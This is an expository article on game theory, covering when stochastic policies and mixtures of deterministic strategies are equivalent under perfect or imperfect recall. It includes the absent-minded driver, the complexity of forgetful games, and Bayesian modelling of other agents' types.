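The number of deterministic strategies grows very quickly with the number of rounds. An agent with two actions, T rounds and no opponent has 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵀ⁻¹ = 2ᵀ − 1 decision points, so it has 2^(2ᵀ − 1) deterministic strategies. The last column gives how many of these strategies a well-chosen mixture needs to imitate a fair coin.

| Rounds | Decision points | Deterministic strategies | Strategies needed |
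|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 128 | 8 |
| 4 | 15 | 32,768 | 16 |
| 5 | 31 | 2,147,483,648 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 9 × 10³⁰⁷ | 1,024 |

Adding an opponent increases these numbers further. If both players choose between two actions in each of three rounds and see each other's past choices, each has 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 decision points and 2²¹ = 2,097,152 deterministic strategies.

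For an agent with perfect recall and D decision points, each with two actions, every stochastic policy is outcome-equivalent to a mixture of at most D + 1 of these deterministic strategies. In the three-round game with an opponent, that is 22 out of more than two million. Whether two strategies are outcome-equivalent depends only on the numbers W(H). At each decision point, the values of W after the two actions must add up to the value before the move, so each decision point contributes one free number, for D in total. A mixture's W is the weighted average of the W values of its deterministic strategies. By Carathéodory's theorem, any average of points in a space of D dimensions is also an average of at most D + 1 of those points.

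A program that only needs to play the game does not have to write out any of these strategies in full. It can draw the action for each history when that history first comes up, and store it in case it is needed again. This produces the same distribution over complete strategies as drawing every action beforehand, even though the program never draws most of them.

### Games without a last move

If the game can go on forever but has finitely many states and actions, it still has only countably many finite histories. We can number them and assign an independent draw to each. Any finite history involves only finitely many of these draws, so the proof above applies unchanged.

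The weights must be defined differently here. If a policy chooses between A and B by tossing a fair coin at every step forever, the weight of any complete strategy would be an infinite product of halves, which is zero. The mixture therefore assigns probabilities to sets of strategies. For example, the set of all strategies that start by playing A, A and B has probability 1/8.

No mixture over countably many deterministic strategies can reproduce a fair coin tossed for ever. Playing alone, a deterministic strategy produces one infinite sequence of actions. In a countable mixture, at least one strategy has positive weight, so its sequence has positive probability. But the coin gives every infinite sequence probability zero, because its first T tosses match any given sequence with probability 1/2ᵀ. A machine with finitely many memory states that randomises only its starting memory therefore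 cannot imitate a repeated coin toss. For the persistent ε-greedy agent, the mixture puts weight 0.8 on "always A" and spreads the remaining 0.2 over uncountably many strategies, because the explorer tosses a coin for ever.

### A strategy indexed by a random point

Robert Aumann extended Kuhn's theorem to infinite games in *Mixed and behavior strategies in infinite extensive games* (1964). The difficulty arises when an agent can observe a continuum of different things, such as a price that may be any real number. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier, 2022) illustrates the problem with ultimatum bargaining, in which one player offers a share between 0 and 1 and the other accepts or rejects it.

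A deterministic reply is a set of acceptable offers. If the offer is random, the probability of agreement is the probability that the offer falls in this set, but some sets are too irregular to have a probability. Heymann and colleagues therefore allow only replies whose acceptable offers form a Borel set, a set that can be built from intervals in countably many steps. They point out that a player who cares only about the worst case does not need this restriction, because she never computes a probability.

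Suppose the second player wants to accept every offer with probability 1/2. The envelope method would toss an independent coin for every offer between 0 and 1. For expected payoffs to exist, acceptance must be a measurable function of the coins and the offer together. If it were, then with probability 1 the accepted offers would make up exactly half of every interval, because independent coins average out. But no measurable set does this, because around almost every one of its points a measurable set fills nearly all of any sufficiently short interval. So acceptance cannot be measurable if every offer has its own independent coin.

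The problem extends beyond independent coins. Defining a mixture requires choosing which sets of strategies have probabilities. If all Borel replies are allowed, no choice makes the action that strategy s takes after offer x a measurable function of s and x together.

In Aumann's solution, the player draws a point w from an auxiliary probability space, such as a uniform number between 0 and 1, which avoids the need for a distribution over the set of strategies. A fixed rule m(w, x), which must be measurable in both arguments, then gives the action for each w and each observation x. For any fixed w, the rule is a deterministic strategy, so w indexes the strategies.

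A player who accepts every offer with probability 1/2 can accept all offers if w is below 1/2 and reject them all otherwise. A player who accepts an offer x with probability x can accept whenever w is less than x, which amounts to drawing a minimum acceptable offer before the bargaining starts and sticking to it. Both rules use the same w for every possible offer, so the player's replies to different offers are linked. This doesn't change the probability of any outcome, because only one offer will be made. The stochastic policy allows such links because it fixes only the probability of each reply to each offer, which is also why it left the coin-tossing agent's counterfactual choices unsettled.

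The same method works for continuous actions. To draw a bid uniformly between 0 and the last bid b, an agent can bid w × b.

One uniform number is also enough for a whole sequence of moves, because its binary digits are independent fair coin tosses that can be divided among the moves. The first move gets digits 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on, the second gets digits 2, 6, 10, 14 and so on, and in general move k gets the digits whose positions are odd multiples of 2^(k−1). Every digit belongs to exactly one move, and the digits for each move form a new uniform number, independent of all the others. An agent that draws w once before play and keeps it can therefore reproduce the fresh independent draws that the original agent made at every step, even if there are infinitely many.

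Heymann and colleagues build their 2022 version of Kuhn's theorem on this device, giving each move its own uniform number. In a mixed strategy, the action at a move may depend on all of the player's numbers. In a behaviour strategy it may depend only on the number for that move, and in a deterministic strategy it depends on none. Every behaviour strategy is therefore a mixed strategy by definition, and the theorem's main claim is the converse, that under perfect recall every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy. Their result covers continuous action sets and allows the order of a player's moves to depend on the play, but it limits the player to finitely many moves. Aumann allowed countably many moves in a fixed order.

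Rapsch (2024), in *Decision making in stochastic extensive form II*, studies games with noise in continuous time, such as a price that follows Brownian motion, the jagged random path common in financial models. Game theorists usually represent chance as a player called "nature" who makes random moves, but Rapsch argues that this does not work for such paths. In the paper's model, a single lottery draw at the start selects one decision tree from a forest of them, and the players gradually learn about the draw. They randomise by responding to outside signals, as in Aumann's approach.

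Continuous time also causes problems for the players' own moves. *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (Rapsch, 2025) shows that when outcomes are paths of actions over time, the theory is well-posed only if the time axis is essentially well-ordered. In a well-ordered set, every non-empty subset has an earliest member. Rounds 1, 2, 3 and so on have this property, but the real line doesn't, because there is no first moment after noon. Rapsch therefore uses a more relaxed model for continuous time. A separate coin for every instant would run into the same obstacle as a separate coin for every offer.

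### Randomisation in statistics

Statisticians faced a one-move version of this question at about the same time. A statistician who must make a decision from data, such as whether to reject a hypothesis, can randomise after seeing the data, with probabilities that depend on it, or draw a complete decision rule at random before the data arrive. Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz studied both methods in *Two methods of randomization in statistics and the theory of games* (1951).

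In a standard example, a statistician tosses a coin ten times to test whether it is fair, and wants to wrongly reject a fair coin exactly 5 per cent of the time. Rejecting at nine or more heads gives an error rate of 11/1,024, or about 1.1 per cent, and rejecting at eight or more gives 56/1,024, or about 5.5 per cent. To get exactly 5 per cent, she can always reject at nine or ten heads and reject at eight with probability 0.893. She gets the same error rate if she instead chooses between the two simple rules before the tosses, taking "eight or more" with probability 0.893 and "nine or more" with probability 0.107.

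If the data are continuous, she may not need to randomise at all, because the variation in the data can replace the coin. *Elimination of Randomization in Certain Statistical Decision Procedures and Zero-Sum Two-Person Games* (Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz, 1951) considers problems with finitely many possible distributions of the data and finitely many decisions. It proves that if no single data value has positive probability under any of the distributions, every randomised decision rule has an equivalent rule without randomisation. The proof uses an extension of Lyapunov's theorem, which describes the values that several measures can take together.

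For example, suppose that offers between 0 and 1 are either uniformly distributed or have the density 2x, which favours high offers. A player who accepts each offer with probability 1/2 can instead accept exactly those between 1/4 and 3/4. This range has probability 1/2 under the uniform distribution and (3/4)² − (1/4)² = 1/2 under the density 2x, so the overall chance of acceptance stays the same in both cases.

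Dvoretzky and colleagues also give counterexamples showing that the result does not extend to infinitely many distributions without new restrictions. Suppose the offer may be uniform on any interval, and the randomised rule accepts each offer with probability one half. A deterministic rule with the same acceptance probabilities would have to accept exactly half of every interval, which is impossible. If every interval has at least some minimum length, however, a rule that accepts and rejects in very thin alternating stripes can come as close to one half as one likes. Dvoretzky and colleagues give general conditions under which a deterministic rule can come within any chosen ε of a randomised one.

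This replacement is weaker than the product mixture. Outcome-equivalence must hold against every strategy of the other agents, and an opponent who can choose any offer is not limited to a finite list of distributions. If she knows that the player accepts offers between 1/4 and 3/4, she can offer 1/4 every time and always have it accepted. Against the coin, no offer has a better than even chance of acceptance.

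### Players who cannot imagine all their actions

The envelope method assumes that the agent can list its future options. Foo and Schipper (2026), in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, study players who cannot, because they are unaware that some actions exist. This is different from not knowing whether somebody has taken an action. Foo and Schipper model unawareness with several game trees, some with fewer actions than others. A player's information set may lie in a smaller tree than the one in which play takes place.

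They prove that for a player with perfect recall, every mixed strategy still has an equivalent behaviour strategy, provided that unawareness never leads the player to believe in past events that didn't happen. In their example of what can go wrong without that condition, player 1 can move left, middle or right, but player 2 cannot conceive of "right". After "middle", player 2 chooses a or b, and if he chooses b he moves again, choosing a′ or b′. After "right", he goes straight to the choice between a′ and b′. The only explanation he can conceive of is that player 1 chose "middle" and he himself chose b, so he treats the two situations as the same.

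Suppose player 2 plays "a and a′" or "b and b′", each with probability 1/2. After "middle" and b, he always plays b′. After "right", he plays a′ half the time. Both histories are in the same information set, where a behaviour strategy has only one probability for a′, so it cannot match both. The game satisfies Foo and Schipper's version of perfect recall because player 2 has not forgotten anything, although he remembers a choice he never made.

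Foo and Schipper also find that perfect recall, which is necessary for the equivalence in ordinary games, is not necessary under unawareness. In one of their examples, a player starts out unaware of two of her actions. If she took either, she would become aware of both but not know which one she had taken, so perfect recall fails. But she cannot choose an action she is unaware of, so she never reaches that point under either kind of strategy, and the two kinds remain equivalent. To make perfect recall necessary again, Foo and Schipper require each player's awareness to stay constant along every path of play.

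The product formula still works in these games when the player has perfect recall and no false beliefs of this kind, since no information set then comes up twice in one play. An outside analyst who knows all the trees can compute the weights. The player herself may be unable to draw a strategy with those weights, because she cannot choose in advance an action for a situation she has not conceived of. Before play, she can mix only over partial strategies that use the actions she knows about. Foo and Schipper therefore treat a mixed strategy as a conjecture about how someone will play, which need not be a plan the player could choose.

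## When the agent does not see or remember its own past actions

Kuhn's theorem requires only perfect recall, so the equivalence does not depend on the full observability that Albrecht and Ramamoorthy assume. When an agent loses track of its own past, the equivalence fails in one or both directions, depending on what the agent forgets.

### Hidden states

Main and Randour also study games in which a player receives only an observation each round and does not see the state or the actions directly. Her strategy must therefore give the same action probabilities after any two histories that produced the same observations. She has perfect recall if the observations identify her own actions. Main and Randour prove that, with perfect recall, every finite machine has an external counterpart that depends only on the observations, even if the machine randomises its starting memory, its actions and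 its memory changes.

The proof goes round by round. The update to the probabilities μ(m) of the memory states depends on the old probabilities, the latest observation and the action the player has just taken, but not on the hidden state. Two histories with the same observations therefore lead to the same μ, and so to the same probability for each action.

For example, suppose the persistent ε-greedy agent is a robot in a dark warehouse, where A means "drive on" and B means "turn". After A, its external counterpart plays A next with probability 17/18 whether the robot has driven down an aisle or into a shelf, because the robot's position does not affect the odds on the random draw.

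Suppose the robot can count its moves but keeps no record of them. An external strategy then has only one distribution for the second move, whatever the first move was. To match the program, it must play A with probability 0.9 on each move. The two moves are then independent, so AA has probability 0.81 instead of the program's 0.85. No external strategy that the robot can carry out therefore reproduces the program.

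### Picking a side twice

In some games this gap halves what the player can win. Suppose a player picks left or right, and then picks again without seeing or remembering her first pick. An opponent, who sees neither pick, guesses left or right once. The player wins 1 if her two picks agree and the opponent guessed the other side, and 0 otherwise.

With a mixed strategy, she tosses a coin before play and follows either "always left" or "always right". Her picks always agree, and the opponent's guess is wrong half the time, so she wins with probability 1/2 whatever the opponent does. She cannot guarantee more, because if the opponent guesses by tossing a coin, she wins with probability at most 1/2 whatever strategy she uses.

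With a behaviour strategy, she picks left with probability p the first time and, independently, with probability q the second time. If the opponent guesses right, she wins with probability pq. If the opponent guesses left, she wins with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). The product of these two numbers is

p(1 − p) × q(1 − q) ≤ 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16,

so they cannot both exceed 1/4. The best guarantee is 1/4, which she gets by tossing a fair coin each time. If she had to pick the same side n times, the same argument would give 1/2ⁿ for independent draws, while the mixed strategy would still guarantee 1/2. With ten picks, the coin-tosser's guarantee is less than one in a thousand.

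Main and Randour give a simpler example with no opponent and no payoffs. A player chooses *a* or *b* in every round and receives the same observation whatever happens. A machine tosses a coin at the start and then plays only *a* or only *b*. To imitate it, a behaviour strategy would have to play *a* after *a* and *b* after *b*, but the player cannot tell which action it played before. A player who saw its own actions could imitate the machine by choosing the first action at random and then repeating it.

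Main and Randour show that a machine with a fixed starting memory cannot reproduce the all-a-or-all-b player, even if it randomises both its actions and its memory changes. It must draw its first action as it plays it, and its memory does not record the result. By contrast, if a machine randomises only its actions, its memory depends on the observations alone, and the machine is always equivalent to a mixture over deterministic strategies.

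Some researchers think mixed strategies don't belong in these games, because following one requires memory. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of the left-or-right game as a forgetful penalty shoot-out. The shooter chooses a direction before the whistle and again just before kicking, and must choose the same one both times to get the shot away. A shooter who follows a mixed strategy has to remember the result of the coin toss, so the paper restricts players to behaviour strategies.

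Whether an agent that forgets its past actions can play a mixture over deterministic strategies depends on what else it forgets. A person who forgets which way she meant to shoot has probably also forgotten the coin toss. But a program that restarts from the same saved file before each move loses its record of past actions and keeps any random number stored in the file. It can use that number to follow the same deterministic strategy throughout, which can do better than a behaviour strategy, which randomises independently at each move.

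### What counts as forgetting

Formally, a player's experience is the sequence of information sets she has met and actions she has taken. She has perfect recall if, within each information set, every history gives her the same experience. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger prove in *Characterizations of Perfect Recall* that the common definitions are equivalent, even in games that never end or have a continuum of actions. They also cite an earlier result that splits perfect recall into three independent conditions: players never forget what they did, they never forget what they knew, and past, present and future have an unambiguous meaning for them.

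Their characterisation treats each choice as the set of outcomes it leaves possible. Perfect recall holds exactly when, for any two choices of the same player, the sets are disjoint or one contains the other. In the left-or-right game, "left first" leaves LL and LR possible, while "left second" leaves LL and RL. These sets share LL but neither contains the other, so the player lacks perfect recall. If she remembered her first pick, "left after left" would contain only LL, which lies inside "left first".

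Perfect recall is necessary and sufficient for Kuhn's theorem. Thompson proved that it is necessary in finite games, and in 1974 Schwarz proved this for infinite games under mild technical assumptions.

Forgetting an observation also breaks the equivalence. Suppose an agent sees a card that is red or black with equal probability, and then either stops or continues. If it continues, it forgets the card and has to name its colour. If the agent tosses a coin beforehand to choose between "continue only on red, then say red" and "continue only on black, then say black", it names the right colour whenever it continues. A behaviour strategy has a single probability of saying red after continuing, so it cannot always say red after a red card and black after a black one.

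The mixture works because an agent that knows it is following "continue only on red" can infer that the card was red. Behaviour strategies never make up for the lost recall. *Perfect recall and the informational contents of strategies in extensive games*, a 1994 Virginia Tech dissertation, shows that mixed strategies fully make up for it exactly when the game satisfies A-loss, a condition weaker than perfect recall that allows a player to forget her own past actions but nothing else.

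The left-or-right game satisfies A-loss. An agent with perfect recall could produce any distribution over LL, LR, RL and RR, and a forgetful agent can produce the same distributions by mixing over the four plans. The card game does not satisfy A-loss. An agent with perfect recall could always continue and always name the right colour, but a forgetful agent that always continues is right only half the time, whatever mixture it uses.

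### The absent-minded driver

In all of these examples the mixture can do more than the stochastic policy. The stochastic policy can do more than the mixture when an agent meets the same information set twice in one play, which game theorists call absent-mindedness. The best-known example comes from *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997). A driver on a motorway gets a payoff of 4 if he takes the second exit, which leads home, 0 if he takes the first, which leads to a disastrous area, and 1 if he passes both and spends the night at a motel. The two intersections look the same to him, and he cannot remember whether he has already passed one.

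The driver has only two deterministic strategies, because he must do the same thing at both intersections. "Always exit" yields 0 and "always continue" yields 1. A mixture of the two never gets him home, and its expected payoff is a weighted average of 0 and 1, so at most 1.

Now let him continue with probability x at each intersection, drawing afresh each time. He reaches the motel with probability x² and home with probability x(1 − x), so his expected payoff is

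x² + 4x(1 − x) = 4x − 3x².

The expected payoff is largest at x = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. A fair coin yields 1.25. Piccione and Rubinstein remark that the situation is more realistic if one imagines that the driver's exit is at the seventeenth intersection. A driver who continued with probability 16/17 at each intersection would then get home about 2.2 per cent of the time, but no deterministic strategy would ever get him there.

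The envelope method fails here because both intersections share one envelope, and to get home the driver needs two draws that come out differently.

An agent acting alone can do strictly better with a stochastic policy than with every deterministic strategy only if it is absent-minded. Piccione and Rubinstein attribute this result to J. R. Isbell, who published it in 1957. Without absent-mindedness, the envelope method turns any stochastic policy into a mixture of deterministic strategies with the same expected payoff. That payoff is an average over the mixture, so at least one strategy in the mixture does as well or better.

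Conversely, in any decision problem with absent-mindedness, some choice of payoffs makes a stochastic policy strictly better than every deterministic one. Suppose a history passes through the same information set twice, and the agent takes one action the first time and a different one the second. Suppose also that every ending reached through this history has a payoff of 1 and all other endings have a payoff of 0. No deterministic strategy can reach the endings with payoff 1, but an agent that gives every action positive probability sometimes will.

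Absent-mindedness also allows a mixture to produce outcome probabilities that no stochastic policy can match. Suppose the driver tosses a coin before setting off and then always exits or always continues. He takes the first exit half the time and reaches the motel half the time. A stochastic policy that exits half the time at the first intersection also exits half the time at the second, so it reaches the motel with probability only 1/4. Combining a coin toss before the trip with new tosses along the way can produce outcome probabilities that neither kind of strategy can produce alone. If the first toss decides whether the driver always exits or tosses a new coin at each intersection, he takes the first exit with probability 3/4 and gets home with probability 1/8. A stochastic policy that took the first exit as often would get him home with probability 3/16, and a mixture of deterministic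 strategies would never get him home.

Piccione and Rubinstein were mainly interested in how the driver's plan can conflict with his reasoning at an intersection. Suppose he can use only deterministic strategies and has planned to continue. When he reaches an intersection, he reasons that it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting is worth 2 on average and continuing only 1. He now wants to exit, although he has learned nothing unexpected and his preferences have not changed.

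Randomising does not remove the conflict. Under the plan x = 2/3, the driver always reaches the first intersection and reaches the second with probability 2/3, so at an intersection he should believe he is at the first with probability 0.6. If he now chooses a new x for this intersection and any later one, the best value is 1/3 rather than the planned 2/3.

Several economists disputed that this is a paradox. *The Absent-Minded Driver*, a reply to Piccione and Rubinstein, argues that the considerations at the planning stage and on the road differ but do not conflict. A calculation supports this if the driver on the road controls only his present choice and takes his choice at the other intersection as given. He is at the second intersection with probability 0.4, so exiting is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2 at the first intersection and 1 at the second, so its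 expected value is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. Since exiting and continuing are worth the same, the driver has no reason to abandon his plan.

In their original paper, Piccione and Rubinstein consider a version of this idea in which the driver's successive selves act independently, and they show that the best plan is then consistent over time. The disagreement is therefore about which question the driver should ask at the intersection. In their answer to the replies, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they say they had aimed to point out major difficulties with the standard model of decisions under imperfect recall.

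### Two states that look the same

An agent that runs for a long time without memory reaches the same information set repeatedly. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, use a small example to show how this affects reinforcement learning. The example has two states, which the agent cannot tell apart, and two actions, A and B. A is right in one state and B in the other. The right action earns +1 and moves the agent to the other state, while the wrong one earns −1 and leaves it where it is.

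An agent that always plays A earns +1 at most once, then stays in the state where A is wrong and earns −1 on every step. Likewise, an agent that always plays B ends up stuck in the state where B is wrong, so any mixture of the two averages −1 per step in the long run.

Now let the agent play A with probability p at every step. It leaves the state where A is right with probability p and the other state with probability 1 − p, so in the long run it spends a fraction 1 − p of its time in the first and p in the second. Its average payoff per step is

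(1 − p)(2p − 1) + p(1 − 2p) = −(1 − 2p)².

This reaches its maximum of 0 at p = 1/2. Flipping a fair coin is therefore the best policy without memory, and it does better than every mixture of fixed actions.

An agent that remembers its last action does better still by always playing the other one. At worst, it earns −1 on the first step and +1 on every later step, so its long-run average is +1. A clock would work as well as a memory, because the agent could play A on odd steps and B on even ones.

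Singh and colleagues discount payoffs by a factor γ per step. With γ = 0.9, the best fixed action is worth at most 1 − 9 = −8 and the fair coin is worth 0. Alternating is worth at least −1 + 9 = 8, and an agent that could see the state would get 10. Scaling up all the payoffs can make these gaps arbitrarily large. They conclude that learning algorithms without memory should search among stochastic policies, although standard theory for fully visible states considers only deterministic ones.

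Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, treats perfect recall as a property of the agent's architecture. A neural network that takes in its whole history of actions and observations has perfect recall. One that responds only to the current observation does not, and neither does a language model whose context window is shorter than the task. He concludes that the stochastic policies of an agent without memory are strictly weaker than mixtures. But his version of Kuhn's theorem establishes this only for agents that are not absent-minded, and an agent without memory usually is. In the two-state example, no mixture of fixed actions reproduces the fair coin, and no policy without memory reproduces a coin toss between "always A" and "always B".

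### Which direction fails

If the player is not absent-minded, the envelope method works no matter what else they forget, so mixed strategies are at least as powerful as behaviour strategies. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger prove that this also holds in infinite games. The table combines this result with the examples above.

| What the agent lacks | Does every mixture have an equivalent stochastic policy? | Does every stochastic policy have an equivalent mixture? | Example |
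|---|---|---|---|
| Sight of the state, with perfect recall | Yes | Yes | Robot in the dark that remembers its moves |
| Memory of its own actions, but no information set comes up twice in one play | No | Yes | Picking a side twice |
| Memory of an earlier observation, but no information set comes up twice in one play | No | Yes | Naming the colour of the card |
| Knowledge of whether it has been in this situation before | No | No | Absent-minded driver |

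An agent that always knows how many moves have taken place cannot be absent-minded, so a clock is enough to keep it out of the last row. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger use a definition of games in which absent-mindedness cannot occur. They describe a choice as the set of outcomes it leaves possible, so the driver's "exit" contains both exits. "Continue" also contains the second exit, because the driver may continue once and then exit. Their definition requires the alternatives at one decision to be disjoint, so it excludes the driver's problem. Piccione and Rubinstein allow such problems and conclude that we must be careful about what an information set means.

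### Games without an equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own. Every finite game has one in mixed strategies, and when the players have perfect recall, Kuhn's theorem gives an equivalent equilibrium in behaviour strategies. *Existence of Nash equilibria in finite extensive form games with imperfect recall* (Wichardt, 2008) shows by example that a game without perfect recall may have no equilibrium in behaviour strategies.

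The left-or-right game is another example. Suppose the opponent guesses left with probability g. The player wins with probability g if she always picks right and 1 − g if she always picks left. One of these is at least 1/2, so in any equilibrium she would win at least half the time. But if her two picks are independent, the opponent always has a guess that limits her chance of winning to 1/4 or less, so no equilibrium exists.

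In a zero-sum game with an equilibrium, it makes no difference which player announces a strategy first. The order matters here, because the player can expect a payoff of only 1/4 if she announces her probabilities first, but 1/2 if the opponent goes first.

Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, generalise Piccione and Rubinstein's idea of separate selves to games with several players and prove that every finite game has an equilibrium of this kind. In the left-or-right game, it is one such equilibrium for everybody to toss a fair coin. If the player's second pick and the opponent's guess are both coin tosses, she wins with probability 1/4 whatever her first pick is, so neither self can gain by changing its pick alone. But "always left" would win half the time against the same opponent.

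### The cost of computing good strategies

Designers sometimes make programs forget on purpose. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of a driving assistant that must judge a human driver's skill but may not store information about her. Poker programs discard unimportant details of the past so they can represent the current situation in more detail. An AI system tested in a simulation may have to act in the real world without knowing what it did in the simulation. The same mathematics applies to team games, because a team whose members cannot communicate behaves like one forgetful player.

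Finding good strategies for such agents is hard even when there is no opponent. For example, suppose chance picks a condition at random from a list of conditions such as "x is true or y is false or z is true". The agent is asked about the condition's variables one at a time, never remembering which condition it is answering for, and wins if its answers satisfy the condition. A deterministic strategy gives each variable a fixed value, so the agent can win every time only if some assignment satisfies the whole list. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is the standard example of an NP-complete problem, for which no known algorithm is fast in all cases.

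Approximating the best achievable payoff is also hard. If every condition has three different variables, an agent that answers at random already wins 7/8 of the time, so the best strategy wins at least that often. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* that when payoffs lie between 0 and 1, it is NP-complete to tell whether an agent can reach a given value or must fall short of it by some fixed amount smaller than 1/8. More generally, the agent's expected payoff is a polynomial in its action probabilities, as in the driver's 4x − 3x², and any polynomial to be maximised over a set of probabilities corresponds to some forgetful agent.

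Games against an opponent are harder still, although two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall can be solved in polynomial time. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (2016) cites a proof that checking for an equilibrium in behaviour strategies is NP-hard, and gives the exact conditions under which one exists when players forget only their own actions. The 2024 paper by Tewolde and colleagues shows that the general problem, at high but finite precision, is complete for Σ₂ᵖ. This class contains questions of the form "is there a strategy such that no reply defeats it?", and most researchers believe it is strictly larger than NP.

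Optimal mixed strategies are somewhat easier to compute than optimal behaviour strategies, even though there are more mixed strategies. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies zero-sum games in which both players forget but always know how many moves have taken place. Finding a strategy with the best guaranteed payoff is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for behaviour strategies, but only Δ₂ᵖ-complete for mixed strategies. Δ₂ᵖ contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm could solve with access to a solver for NP problems.

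Carminati and colleagues solve such games by converting them to games with perfect recall, in which a player tracks which positions are still possible given her plan. In the card game, a player who plans to continue only on red knows after continuing that the card is red. If she plans to continue on both colours, both remain possible and she must give the same answer for both. The converted game can be exponentially larger, so they developed a compact representation whose size depends mainly on how much a player can forget. Solving games this way is much faster than with earlier methods when players can forget only a little.

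In a 2026 paper, Tewolde and colleagues tested several algorithms for finding behaviour strategies on 61 single-agent problems. A commercial solver that guarantees the best answer failed on all but tiny instances. The other algorithms looked for strategies that no small change to the probabilities would improve. The most successful was regret matching, which is used in several strong poker programs. For each action, it keeps a running total of how much better that action would have done than the current strategy, and it plays actions in proportion to their positive totals. It was often several orders of magnitude faster than gradient descent, and it found strategies that were at least as good.

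Zheng, Sim and Varvitsiotis (2026), in *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization*, look for proofs that a strategy is the best possible. For the driver, such a proof fits on one line:

4/3 − (4x − 3x²) = 3(x − 2/3)².

A square is never negative, so no x yields more than 4/3. Their method searches for identities of this kind among polynomials of increasing degree. For a single agent that is not absent-minded, it always finds the exact optimum by a degree that depends on the number of information sets. With several players, it converges to an equilibrium in behaviour strategies if one exists and otherwise certifies that none does.

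The method works at its first step if the payoffs are concave and simple sums of squares can certify this. A payoff is concave if the average of two strategies always earns at least the average of their payoffs. The driver's payoff is concave, but the payoff in the left-or-right game is not. Against a coin-tossing opponent, "always left" and "always right" each win with probability 1/2, while the strategy halfway between them, which tosses a fair coin at each pick, wins with probability 1/4. Leon, Sakos and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies*, note that concave games always have an equilibrium and prove that checking whether a game is concave is NP-hard. They use sums of squares to certify that a game is concave or, when they cannot, to find the nearest game that has such a certificate.

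## When an observer models the agent, with a full view and with a partial one

Two outcome-equivalent agents look the same to any observer, so a modeller can describe an agent in whichever form is more convenient. But the calculations are easy to get wrong when the agent's program draws random numbers internally. A partial view adds another difficulty, because the probability of the agent's next action given what the modeller has seen does not depend on the agent alone.

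### Updating beliefs over types

With a full view, HBA can use the product posterior, which starts from a prior P(θ) for each type:

Pr(θ | H) ∝ P(θ) × π(H₀, a₀, θ) × … × π(Hₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁, θ).

Suppose a modeller considers two types equally likely. The first is the ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.2 and fresh draws, which plays B with probability 0.1, and the second plays B with probability 0.3 at every step. If the agent now plays B, the modeller's belief in the ε-greedy type falls from 1/2 to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 1/4.

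Suppose the agent really is ε-greedy, and the modeller's copy of the type is a program that draws its random number internally. When the modeller calls the program for the probability of the observed action B, it draws a new number, independent of the agent's. In 80 per cent of cases it returns 0. The modeller's belief in the true type then falls to zero and stays there, because each update multiplies the current belief. In the other 20 per cent it returns 0.5, and the belief rises to 5/8 when it should have fallen to 1/4.

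Since the agent plays B one time in ten, each step eliminates the true type with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The modeller has ruled it out with probability 57 per cent after ten steps and 98 per cent after fifty. The calls also distort the belief when the agent plays A. They return 1 or 0.5 instead of the correct 0.9, and over a long run of A's their geometric mean is about 0.87.

The modeller can avoid both errors by averaging over the internal draw before multiplying. For ε-greedy selection the average is easy to calculate. If the program is a black box, the modeller can call it many times and average the results. With N calls, the probability that every call returns 0 for B is 0.8ᴺ, which is 11 per cent for ten calls and 0.1 per cent for thirty.

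Averaging separately at each step gives the wrong probabilities when a random draw persists across steps. For the agent that decides once whether to explore, multiplying the separate averages gives BB a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.05. If the rival type again plays B with probability 0.3 at every step, the belief in the persistent type after BB should be 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.09), or 36 per cent, but the separate averages give 10 per cent.

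One remedy is to use the type's external counterpart, which updates the probability of each possible draw after every action. The other is to make the draw part of the type. The modeller splits the persistent type's prior of 0.5 between an "explorer" type (0.1) and a "greedy" type (0.4). After BB, the greedy type has weight zero, the explorer 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 and the rival 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.045, so the explorer's share is again 36 per cent. The two remedies always agree, because the weights of the split types add up to P(θ)W(H), and W(H) is also the product of the external counterpart's action probabilities.

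Splitting works well when there are few persistent draws. With fresh draws, the modeller would need a separate type for every possible sequence, which means 1,024 types after ten yes-or-no draws. Averaging needs only one type.

### Predicting well without knowing the type

Albrecht and colleagues prove that the product posterior eventually leads to correct predictions if the other players' types stay fixed, the true types are among the hypothesised ones and every hypothesised type has a positive prior. For any δ > 0, there is a time after which the true probability of every possible continuation of the game is between 1 − δ and 1 + δ times the probability HBA assigns to it. The proof extends a 1993 result of Kalai and Lehrer to games with changing states by treating the state changes as the moves of an extra player.

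HBA may still never learn which type is the true one. Their example is a player that answers C with C but, after a D, switches permanently to D with probability λ. HBA initially assigns equal probability to two possible types, λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.5. If HBA plays D and the other player switches at once, the probability of λ = 0.5 rises to 5/6 and stays there, because both types play D from then on.

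If HBA never plays D, it learns nothing about λ. It predicts the actual play perfectly, but it would estimate a 0.3 probability that playing D triggers the switch, when the true probability is 0.1 or 0.5. This error matters because HBA uses such forecasts to decide whether playing D is worthwhile. The theorem covers only continuations that can occur under the strategies in use, so it gives no guarantee about actions that HBA never takes.

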